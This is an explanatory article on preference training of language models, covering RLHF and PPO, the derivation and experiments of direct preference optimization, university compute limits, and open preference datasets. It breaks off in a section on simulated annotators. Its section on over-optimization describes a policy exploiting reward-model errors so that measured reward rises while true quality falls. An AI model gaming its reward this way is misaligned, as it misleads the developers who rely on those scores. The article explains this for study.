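# Direct preference optimization and how universities entered alignment training research

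## What preference training is and what universities lacked in 2022

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. A pretrained model can continue a web page well, but answering a question helpfully is a different task. In preference training, people or other models compare answers to the same prompt, and the developers adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. This makes the model somewhat better at answering helpfully.

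The classic method of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers developed it on simulated robots and Atari games, then applied it to text summaries, and by 2022 OpenAI was using it to train models to follow instructions of every kind. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which a Stanford group published in May 2023, uses the same kind of data but a much simpler training process, and it brought many academic groups into the field. "Academic" is a loose term here, because some of the groups are nonprofits, others are mixed teams of university and company researchers, and several of the things they depended on (model weights, datasets, and the models used to judge outputs) came from companies.

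### The three steps of RLHF

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT, using a recipe that most later work copies or simplifies.

OpenAI began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A team of about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The resulting SFT model is the starting point for the policy. "Policy" is the usual name for the language model in training, viewed as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. A frozen copy of the SFT model serves as the reference model.

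Imitation training is limited because somebody has to write every good answer. Questions of tone, politeness and safety also rarely have a single correct answer, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. So the next step is to collect comparisons. OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 preference pairs, each with a chosen answer and a rejected one.

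Liu and colleagues give a real pair from a public dataset. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that the user should check a recent source. The label records only that the user preferred the second answer, not whether the name, the caution or the extra length was the reason.

A reward model turns such pairs into scores. It is usually a language model whose last layer has made way for one that outputs a single number. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

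$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $r$ the score. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. With equal scores, each answer has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point makes that 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Training then minimizes this loss:

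$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The symbol $\phi$ stands for the reward model's adjustable parameters, $D$ for the dataset of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over it. The loss is small when the reward model gives a high probability to the choices people made. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score would not change it.

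People disagree, which limits how good the scores can get. OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Its reward models predicted the preferences of labellers whose data they were trained on with 72% accuracy, and those of other labellers with just under 70%.

In the last step the policy writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the policy to raise the scores. This step used 31,000 prompts and no new human labels. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, write the goal in its standard form:

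$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The policy is $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. The first term is the average score of the policy's own answers. The second is the KL penalty. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the policy and the reference model give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the policy shifts towards answers the reference model would rarely give. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, so a large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference model, while a small one lets it move further away to increase its reward. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only accurate on text similar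 to its training data. Without the penalty, the policy may also end up repeating one high-scoring answer.

Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger. They preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time when the two models were the same size. Ouyang and colleagues caution that the model fits the preferences of a particular group, mostly English-speaking contractors in the United States and Southeast Asia who followed OpenAI's written instructions.

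### Why PPO is costly

Text consists of discrete words, so a developer cannot simply differentiate the score of a sampled answer and follow the gradient. The last step therefore needs reinforcement learning, which requires a good deal of hardware. PPO in its usual form keeps four models in memory.

| Model | During PPO | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | in training | writes the answers |
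| Reference | frozen | supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty |
| Reward | frozen | scores each finished answer |
| Value | in training | predicts the score to expect from a partly written answer |

The value model, the least obvious of these, predicts the reward. A score of 3 can be high for a hard prompt and low for an easy one, so PPO compares the actual reward with this prediction. It then makes words that led to a better result than predicted more probable, and the others less probable. PPO also clips each change. Once a word's probability has moved by more than a set fraction, typically 10 or 20%, the algorithm gives no further credit for moving it in that direction, which keeps a lucky batch from ruining the policy. Each update changes the policy slightly, so its old answers no longer represent it and it has to generate new ones. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning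 Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) gives this constant resampling and the four models as the main reasons PPO needs so much computing power.

Online training samples new answers from the current policy, while offline training uses a fixed set of answers collected beforehand. DPO in its original form is offline.

Santacroce, Lu and colleagues at Microsoft (2023) estimated in *Efficient RLHF* that full PPO on a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 220 gigabytes of GPU memory, even when it handles one example at a time. They did not run it, citing "its extreme cost". Instead they used LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small added matrices, and this reduced the total to 68 gigabytes. Each example then took 18.8 seconds, of which 17.2 went on inference (writing and scoring answers) and 1.5 on updating the parameters.

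Some methods reduce the compute needed for training. OpenAI used reward models of 6 billion parameters even for its 175-billion-parameter policy, partly to save compute and partly because training larger ones could be unstable. A simpler method, best-of-N sampling, does not use PPO. The policy generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the top one. The policy needs no further training, but each answer takes N times as much compute to produce.

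### Win rates, judges and over-optimization

Researchers usually report results as a win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins against a fixed opponent. At OpenAI, people judged those comparisons. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a project at Stanford and the University of Toronto, used language models instead. A model used this way is called an LLM judge. The project compared each model's responses with those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 on 805 instructions. A single GPT-4 judge agreed with human annotators 65% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other (66%). It could therefore serve as a cheaper substitute for one annotator, but it was about as unreliable as an annotator on any single pair.

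A rising reward is weaker evidence of improvement than a rising win rate, because the reward model only approximates human judgment. If a developer optimizes the policy hard enough for high scores, it starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and true quality falls while the measured reward still climbs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect, called over-optimization, at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of responses, then optimized the policy against the smaller models and treated the large model's scores as the true ones.

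The true score rose and then fell. It followed $d\,(a - b\,d)$ for best-of-N and $d\,(a - b\log d)$ for PPO, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The constant $a$ determines the early rise and $b$ the later decline, so for best-of-N the true score peaks at $d = a/(2b)$. Larger reward models and more data both helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat guessing.

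One result from Gao and colleagues does not fit easily with the standard account of the KL penalty. In their experiments, the penalty acted like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved from its starting point, but at any given distance the true score was no better than without the penalty. They warn that this may depend on their settings.

The amount of preference data affects how far a policy can safely move from its starting model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a rule for this and test it on up to 300,000 synthetic comparisons. Under the rule, the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows. The sensible limit on $K$ therefore grows with the logarithm of $M$, so ten times as many comparisons raise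 it by only a fixed amount. This is fairly good news for small groups, since the first tens of thousands of pairs matter much more than the next hundred thousand. However, the theory assumes that the quality of answers follows a bell curve and that their scores are independent, and the labels in the tests came from a model.

### What a university group lacked in 2022

By OpenAI's own figures, RLHF took far less computing than pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues reported that PPO training of their largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations per second), against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. An A100, the standard data-centre GPU of the time, peaks at about 310 trillion operations per second. At that speed, which no real job reaches, one A100 would need about 190 days for the PPO training and 32 years for the pretraining. Most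 of the computing therefore went into the model that RLHF starts from, and OpenAI did not release GPT-3's weights.

Few universities could make their own large models. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, counted 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022. Industrial labs working alone made 16 of them, and academic institutions working alone made one. Some companies published weights that year, including Meta with its OPT models, but outsiders had no strong, compact base model to train until Meta released LLaMA in early 2023.

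Universities also lacked GPUs. Besiroglu and colleagues found that in papers at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference, groups with industry ties reported hardware five times as powerful as other groups did. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academics in April 2024 about the hardware they could use. The typical respondent could have four GPUs for some days at a time. Of those surveyed, 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and 41% said their cluster could not run one job across several machines. These shares are rough because the survey was small and spread by word of mouth. Conditions in 2022 were probably no better. The common GPUs in the survey had 24, 48 or 80 gigabytes of memory, so four of them provide 96, 192 or 320 gigabytes. Only four 80-gigabyte GPUs would provide the 220 gigabytes that Santacroce and colleagues estimated for full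 PPO on a 7-billion-parameter model.

Many research grants could cover the cost of preference labels. Dubois and colleagues report that simulated labels cost $6 per thousand and were 50 times cheaper than human ones, which implies about $300 per thousand for human labels, or around $3,000 for ten thousand comparisons. But OpenAI had advantages besides money. It screened and trained its contractors, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Most of its prompts came from customers trying out earlier models, and more than half of those asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming. Public datasets leaned towards tasks that software can grade, such as classification. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large public collections, the resulting models did slightly worse on customers' prompts than its plain SFT model.

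Universities also lacked code and know-how. Dubois and colleagues name the lack of validated implementations as one of three obstacles to research on human feedback, along with the price of labels and the absence of a trusted automatic evaluation. Companies published so little that outsiders could not tell which parts of the training process mattered. Outsiders learned only later that text-davinci-003 was the only one of OpenAI's instruction-following models trained with PPO, and that its predecessor had already worked very well without it. PPO is also sensitive to implementation details, and PhD students mostly work alone or in small teams without engineers.

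By the spring of 2023, universities had access to model weights but mostly lacked the other resources needed for preference training. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert recalls that many groups were then struggling to reproduce the pipeline in the open, and that most models described as "aligned" had only had SFT. Alpaca and Vicuna, two well-known university chatbots of that spring, were trained this way. The missing steps could improve a model. In AlpacaFarm, PPO raised the win rate of a fine-tuned LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters from 44% to 55%. But the university team relied on companies for much of what it used. The base model came from Meta, the simulated annotators and the fixed opponent for measuring win rates came from OpenAI, and 129 of the test instructions came from Anthropic.

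## The DPO loss, derived and tested

Direct preference optimization removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning, the two parts of RLHF that gave small groups the most trouble. The developer minimizes a single loss on a fixed set of preference pairs, much as in supervised fine-tuning. Rafailov and colleagues derived this loss from the same KL-penalized objective that PPO maximizes, so in theory the two methods have the same optimal policy. The derivation has four steps and needs little beyond logarithms and the Bradley-Terry formula.

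### From the RLHF objective to a loss on pairs

The derivation begins by solving the objective exactly, for an arbitrary reward function $r$. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers, so for any one prompt both terms of the objective fit under a single average:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

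Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum, and the reward can move inside the logarithm as $e^{r/\beta}$:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\Big]$$

This would be a KL divergence between the policy and the denominator if the denominator were a probability distribution. It isn't one, because its values over all possible answers do not add up to 1. Dividing each value by their sum, $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, solves that problem and leaves over a term, $-\log Z(x)$, that does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore

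$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, the reference model gives each 50%, and one earns a reward one point higher. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives the better answer 73% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$ it does so 88% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it almost always does.

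*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this formula to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, which language model researchers largely rediscovered. A year before DPO, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interpreted it as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. But the formula is hard to use directly because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about $10^{470}$ possible 100-token answers.

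Rafailov and colleagues got around this by turning the formula the other way. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

This second step expresses a reward function in terms of its optimal policy. The first term on the right, the implicit reward, is positive when the policy gives an answer a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative when it gives a lower one.

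The third step substitutes this expression into the Bradley-Terry model. $Z(x)$ is still impossible to compute, but the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when Bradley-Terry subtracts one score from the other:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)$$

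Finally, the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ takes the place of the unknown optimum $\pi^*$, and training looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. This is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ is the implicit reward of the policy in training.

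The DPO loss is the loss for training a reward model, with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's score. This is why the paper is subtitled *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that a scaled log-ratio of two language models, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, can express every reward function up to an amount that depends only on the prompt. Adding such an amount to a reward function changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy. Among reward functions that differ only by such an amount, exactly one has the log-ratio form. The proof requires that $\beta$ is positive and that the reference model gives every answer some probability, however small.

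The gradient of the loss shows what training does to the policy:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The last bracket pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ in front of it is a weight between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the implicit reward is much higher for the rejected answer and close to 0 when it is much higher for the chosen one, so training concentrates on the pairs the policy still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a simpler method, unlikelihood training, which raises one probability and lowers the other without this weighting. On Reddit posts, the resulting model wrote a few words and then kept repeating "when".

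*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes several other methods from the same period that also avoid reinforcement learning. One of them, SLiC-HF, requires the chosen answer's log-probability to exceed the rejected answer's by a fixed amount, and adds an imitation term to keep the text sensible. Another, RRHF, ranks several answers at once but still needs a reward model to supply the ranking. Unlike the losses in both methods, DPO's loss follows from the RLHF objective and has the reference model built in.

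### One preference pair, worked through

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a value of around −50 is ordinary for an answer of a few dozen words. Take a pair with these values and $\beta = 0.1$:

| Answer | Log-probability, reference model | Log-probability, policy | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −50 | −47 | +3 | +0.3 |
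| Rejected | −48 | −51 | −3 | −0.3 |

When the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, both changes are zero at the start of training. The loss is then $-\log\sigma(0) = -\log 0.5 \approx 0.693$, and the weight in the gradient is 0.5, whatever the data.

The policy in the table has moved away from that starting point. The margin, meaning the change for the chosen answer minus the change for the rejected one, is $3-(-3) = 6$. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives 0.6, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.6) \approx 0.437$. The weight on this pair has fallen to $\sigma(-0.6) \approx 0.35$, about 30% below its starting value. The reference model made the rejected answer about 7 times as probable as the chosen one, but the policy makes the chosen answer about 55 times as probable.

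The loss depends only on the margin. A policy with log-probabilities of −53 and −57 would have the same margin and the same loss, even though the chosen answer had become less probable. This happens in real training runs.

Each pair requires four log-probabilities, two from the policy and two from the reference model. The policy generates no text during training. The reference model never changes, so a developer can compute its values once and store them. According to Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, this halves peak memory use. PPO keeps four models in memory, while DPO needs two, or one if the reference values are on disk.

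### What beta does

In theory, $\beta$ has the same role in DPO as in RLHF. The ideal margin for a pair is the difference between the two true rewards, divided by $\beta$. If the rewards differ by one point, the ideal margin is 10 with $\beta = 0.1$ and 2 with $\beta = 0.5$. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries.

The best value of $\beta$ depends on the model and the data. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) tested a range of values on two 7-billion-parameter models. Lowering $\beta$ generally improved results on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, until the constraint became too weak.

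However, $\beta$ also multiplies the gradient, so a lower value makes each training step smaller. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, tested this by training a model with 4 billion parameters at a fixed learning rate. With $\beta = 0.01$, the policy ended at a KL divergence of 0.54 per token from the reference model. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.002 raised this to 0.83, as theory would suggest, but at 0.0005 the policy barely moved because the gradients were too weak. These values are far below those most people use, and the experiment used plain gradient descent. AdamW, a more common optimizer that adapts its step sizes, partly hides the effect. At ordinary settings, a smaller $\beta$ should still let the policy move further from the reference model, but how far it moves also depends on the learning rate and on when training stops.

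The DPO loss depends on $\beta$ and the margin only through their product, so a margin of 6 with $\beta = 0.1$ and a margin of 60 with $\beta = 0.01$ both give a loss of 0.437, even though the two policies would differ greatly in their distance from the reference model. A group that tries several values of $\beta$ therefore cannot pick the best one by comparing training losses, and has to look at the KL divergence and the answers themselves.

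### What the derivation guarantees

If its assumptions hold, the policy with the lowest DPO loss is also the best policy under the KL-penalized objective, for the reward that produced the preferences. A perfect reward model followed by perfect reinforcement learning would produce the same policy. The assumptions are fairly demanding. People's choices have to follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the data has to be plentiful and include the kinds of answers the policy might give. The network has to be able to represent the optimal distribution (Korbak and colleagues had already pointed out that it may not be able to), and training has to find the minimum.

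With a limited dataset, DPO and PPO can end up with different policies. DPO compares only the answers in its dataset, and any change in the probability of other answers is a side effect. PPO's result depends on how well the reward model judges answers that no labeller has seen. The mathematics does not show which method works better with, say, 100,000 pairs.

The derivation also doesn't guarantee that the trained policy will favour the chosen answer in every pair. In the example above, the reference model favours the rejected answer by 2 units of log-probability. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy reverses this only if the true rewards differ by more than 0.2, meaning people would pick the chosen answer more than 55% of the time. If the preference is weaker, the KL penalty keeps the optimal policy in favour of the rejected answer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence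 of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO stops being equivalent to RLHF in such cases, and that its loss can keep falling while the policy still prefers the rejected answer. But they concede that the optimal RLHF policy prefers the rejected answer there too, so the problem seems to lie mostly in the objective that the two methods share.

### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on film reviews, Reddit summaries and dialogue. The film review test was the most controlled. They trained GPT-2-large, a small model from 2019, to continue the first few tokens of an IMDb review in a positive tone. An existing sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so they could measure exactly how well each method did. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier to label all six possible pairs per opening, for a total of 150,000 preference pairs.

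The researchers then did 22 training runs with DPO, PPO and simpler methods, varying how close each run had to stay to the reference model. Every 100 steps they recorded the average reward and the KL divergence from the reference model. Comparing both is fairer than comparing reward alone, since a method can often get more reward by drifting further. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, even beating a version of PPO that received the classifier's own scores instead of a learned reward model's.

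That last result is good evidence that DPO is easier to get right, but weaker evidence that it is the better method. PPO with the true reward was trained to maximize the same quantity the test measured, so no other method could have beaten it if it had reached its optimum. DPO's lead therefore shows how far these PPO runs fell short, even though the researchers had tuned one of the two implementations. PPO did better in later comparisons that tuned it more carefully.

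The summary test was closer to real use. The policy was GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already fine-tuned with supervision on summaries of Reddit posts. The preference pairs came from human labellers who had compared summaries by a different but similar model. GPT-4 judged each method's summaries against ones written by people. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, both at a temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token. DPO also beat the best result from best-of-N sampling. At higher temperatures, which make the output more random, PPO's win rate fell as low as the base model's, while DPO's held up much better. The researchers had hardly tuned $\beta$, so DPO might have done somewhat better with more tuning.

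To check the judge, Rafailov and colleagues asked 25 volunteers to compare summaries, and counted the answers of the 24 who finished on time. The volunteers preferred DPO's summary to PPO's in 58% of 272 direct comparisons. The margin of error would be about six percentage points either way if these judgements were all independent, but most pairs had two raters, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger. The volunteers were all current or recent Stanford students or visitors, mostly in computer science, and their tastes may differ from those of other readers.

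GPT-4's judgments matched the volunteers' about as often as the volunteers agreed with each other. But the result for DPO against PPO depended on the wording of the prompt. When the only criterion was which summary better covered the important points, DPO won 47% of the comparisons, so PPO came out ahead. When the prompt also included concision, DPO won 54%. Rafailov and colleagues used the second prompt for their main results because its win rates were generally closer to the human ones. That choice is reasonable, but the change in wording shifted DPO's win rate by seven points, which is more than its four-point lead over PPO in the main summary test.

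"Direct Preference Optimization" also tested the Reddit-trained models on unfamiliar text by having them summarize news articles. DPO's summaries beat those in the news dataset in 36% of comparisons, and PPO's did in 26%. Both methods did much worse than on Reddit posts, but DPO kept its lead even though PPO had trained on additional unlabeled Reddit posts. The paper calls this initial evidence, which seems right for a single change of topic.

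The dialogue test is the weakest part of the case against PPO, because it had no working PPO model. The test used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless set of 170,000 dialogues, each ending in a chosen and a rejected answer. No supervised model was available, so the researchers fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on the chosen answers and used the result as the reference model. For PPO they tried a public model trained on the same data, but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia model.

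They therefore used best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO. DPO matched or beat it while generating only one answer per prompt. Of the methods that needed little enough compute for practical use, only DPO improved on the chosen answers in the dataset. Best-of-128 is a strong baseline, but the test does not measure what a good PPO run would have achieved.

Some of the chosen answers were also poor. For the question "what is 7 plus 2", the chosen answer in the dataset is "11". The DPO model answered nine, then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". GPT-4 preferred "11", calling it direct and accurate.

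GPT-4 also tends to favour long answers, and the dialogue prompt did not ask for concision, so length could have inflated DPO's win rate. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024), which three of DPO's authors co-wrote, examined this with the original code. In the dialogue data, chosen answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones, at about 80 tokens against 76, yet the DPO model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data. When Park and colleagues added a length penalty, the dialogue answers became much shorter and the win rate did not fall, so length probably does not explain most of DPO's success on this task.

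None of the models in these experiments had more than 6 billion parameters, and Rafailov and colleagues left tests of much larger models to future work. They also noticed a slight drop in performance late in the dialogue training, which led them to ask whether over-optimization occurs in DPO.

The paper was nonetheless a quick success. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards* (Globerson, Saenko and colleagues, 2023) listed it as one of two runners-up for the main prize at a conference that accepted 3,540 papers. A few weeks later, the machine learning researcher and teacher Andrew Ng cited it in *Outstanding Research Without Massive Compute* as proof that universities could still do leading work on language models. Ng noted that the French company Mistral was already using DPO in Mixtral, a far larger model than any the Stanford group had trained.

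## Getting preference data without a paid labelling workforce

Even with DPO, a small group needs preference pairs, usually thousands or tens of thousands. Rafailov and colleagues paid nobody to label theirs, and most academic groups have likewise trained on data released by others or had a language model do the labelling. The released data comes from companies, votes on internet forums, and volunteers or paid study participants.

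### The open datasets

The table lists general-purpose datasets that recur in this research. Most of the sizes are the number of pairs left after Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) cleaned the public files for *Unpacking DPO and PPO*.

| Dataset | Maker | Who judged the answers | Pairs | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Anthropic | crowdworkers | 158,530 | MIT |
| HelpSteer | NVIDIA | trained annotators | 9,270 | CC-BY |
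| HelpSteer3-Preference | NVIDIA | specialist annotators | 40,476 | CC-BY |
| Stanford Human Preferences 2 | Stanford | forum users | over 500,000 | CC-BY-SA for Stack Exchange, Reddit's own terms for the rest |
| OpenAssistant | volunteers, with the nonprofit LAION | volunteers | 17,966 | Apache 2.0 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | LMSYS, a group based at UC Berkeley | website visitors | 20,465 | CC-BY for prompts, CC-BY-NC for answers |
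| Chatbot Arena 2024 | LMSYS | website visitors | 34,269 | Apache 2.0 |
| UltraFeedback | Tsinghua University and partners | GPT-4 | 60,908 | MIT |
| Nectar | UC Berkeley | GPT-4 | 180,099 | Apache 2.0 |

MIT, Apache and CC-BY licences allow commercial use. CC-BY-NC forbids it, and CC-BY-SA requires anyone who shares an adapted version to keep the same licence.

The DPO paper's dialogue test used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic made it. Crowdworkers chatted with the company's models and picked one of two replies at each turn. Anthropic mostly let them decide what "helpful" meant, and vetted them on the quality of their writing without checking their labels. When it drew up its list of preferred workers, about 20 people had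 produced some 80% of the data. Anthropic's researchers later agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of a sample of pairs. The workers did little fact-checking and often preferred answers with web links that did not work.

NVIDIA put more effort into each label. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025), the latest version of its dataset, used more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions, recruited by two contractors. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science questions and work experience for code. Three to five of them compared each pair of responses, on a scale from the first being much better to the second being much better. NVIDIA kept the three ratings that agreed best and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. Agreement in the finished dataset is very high (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect), partly because of this filtering.

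Forum votes cost nothing to collect. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset pairs two comments under the same post and uses their votes as the label. Older comments have had more time to collect votes, so, according to *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a comment counts as preferred only if it has more votes and has not been visible for longer. Datasets built this way can be very large, but people can upvote a joke as easily as a correct answer. People also wrote all the comments, so many look little like what a policy would produce.

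OpenAssistant relied entirely on volunteers to write and rank messages. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) report in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that more than 13,500 people contributed through a website with points and leaderboards, producing 161,443 messages in 35 languages, mostly English and Spanish. The volunteers ranked replies written by other volunteers, whereas OpenAI's labellers had ranked a model's replies. Kilcher and colleagues suspect this is one reason their RLHF models did not improve on SFT as consistently as OpenAI's had.

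Visitors to Chatbot Arena put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. They come for free access to the models, and their votes are a by-product. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited participants for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. These 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and scored the answers from 1 to 100. They earned £9 an hour for a task of about 70 minutes, or roughly £16,000 in total wages. Each score is linked to a profile of the person who gave it, while the other datasets include little such information.

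### How UltraFeedback turns GPT-4 scores into pairs

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) replaced human annotators with GPT-4. They started with 63,967 prompts from six public collections, including ChatGPT conversations that users had shared and questions with false premises. For each prompt, they randomly chose four models from a pool of 17, which ranged from the small Alpaca-7B to GPT-4. The pool included several sizes of the same model family so that one writing style would appear in both good and bad answers. They also told each model to follow a particular principle, such as honesty, which made the answers more varied.

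The team then showed GPT-4 the prompt with all four answers together, which helps keep the scoring consistent. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using a written description of what each score means, and gave a reason for each score. This produced scores for 255,864 answers. Each set of four answers can form up to six pairs, and the whole dataset yields 340,025 pairs.

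DPO users normally take only one pair per prompt. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) described a common way to choose it in *Zephyr*, a paper on a chat model from Hugging Face. They averaged each answer's four scores, took the answer with the highest average as the chosen one, and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. If the averages are 4.5, 4, 3.25 and 2, the first answer is the chosen one and each of the others has a one-in-three chance of being the rejected one. Always rejecting the worst answer would have made the pairs too easy and too similar. The pair doesn't include the scores, so DPO treats a lead of half a point the same as a lead of two and a half.

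GPT-4's scores help predict human preferences. Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback alone and tested it on four datasets of human preferences. It predicted the human choice 65 to 68% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other on such tasks.

### Testing methods on simulated people

A training method that works with GPT-4's labels might still fail with human ones. Dubois and colleagues built AlpacaFarm partly to check this. They simulated a pool of 13 annotators by combining different OpenAI models with different prompts, formats and examples. The pool's labels cost $6 per thousand and agreed with human labels about as often as people agreed with each other. They also flipped 25% of the training labels at random.

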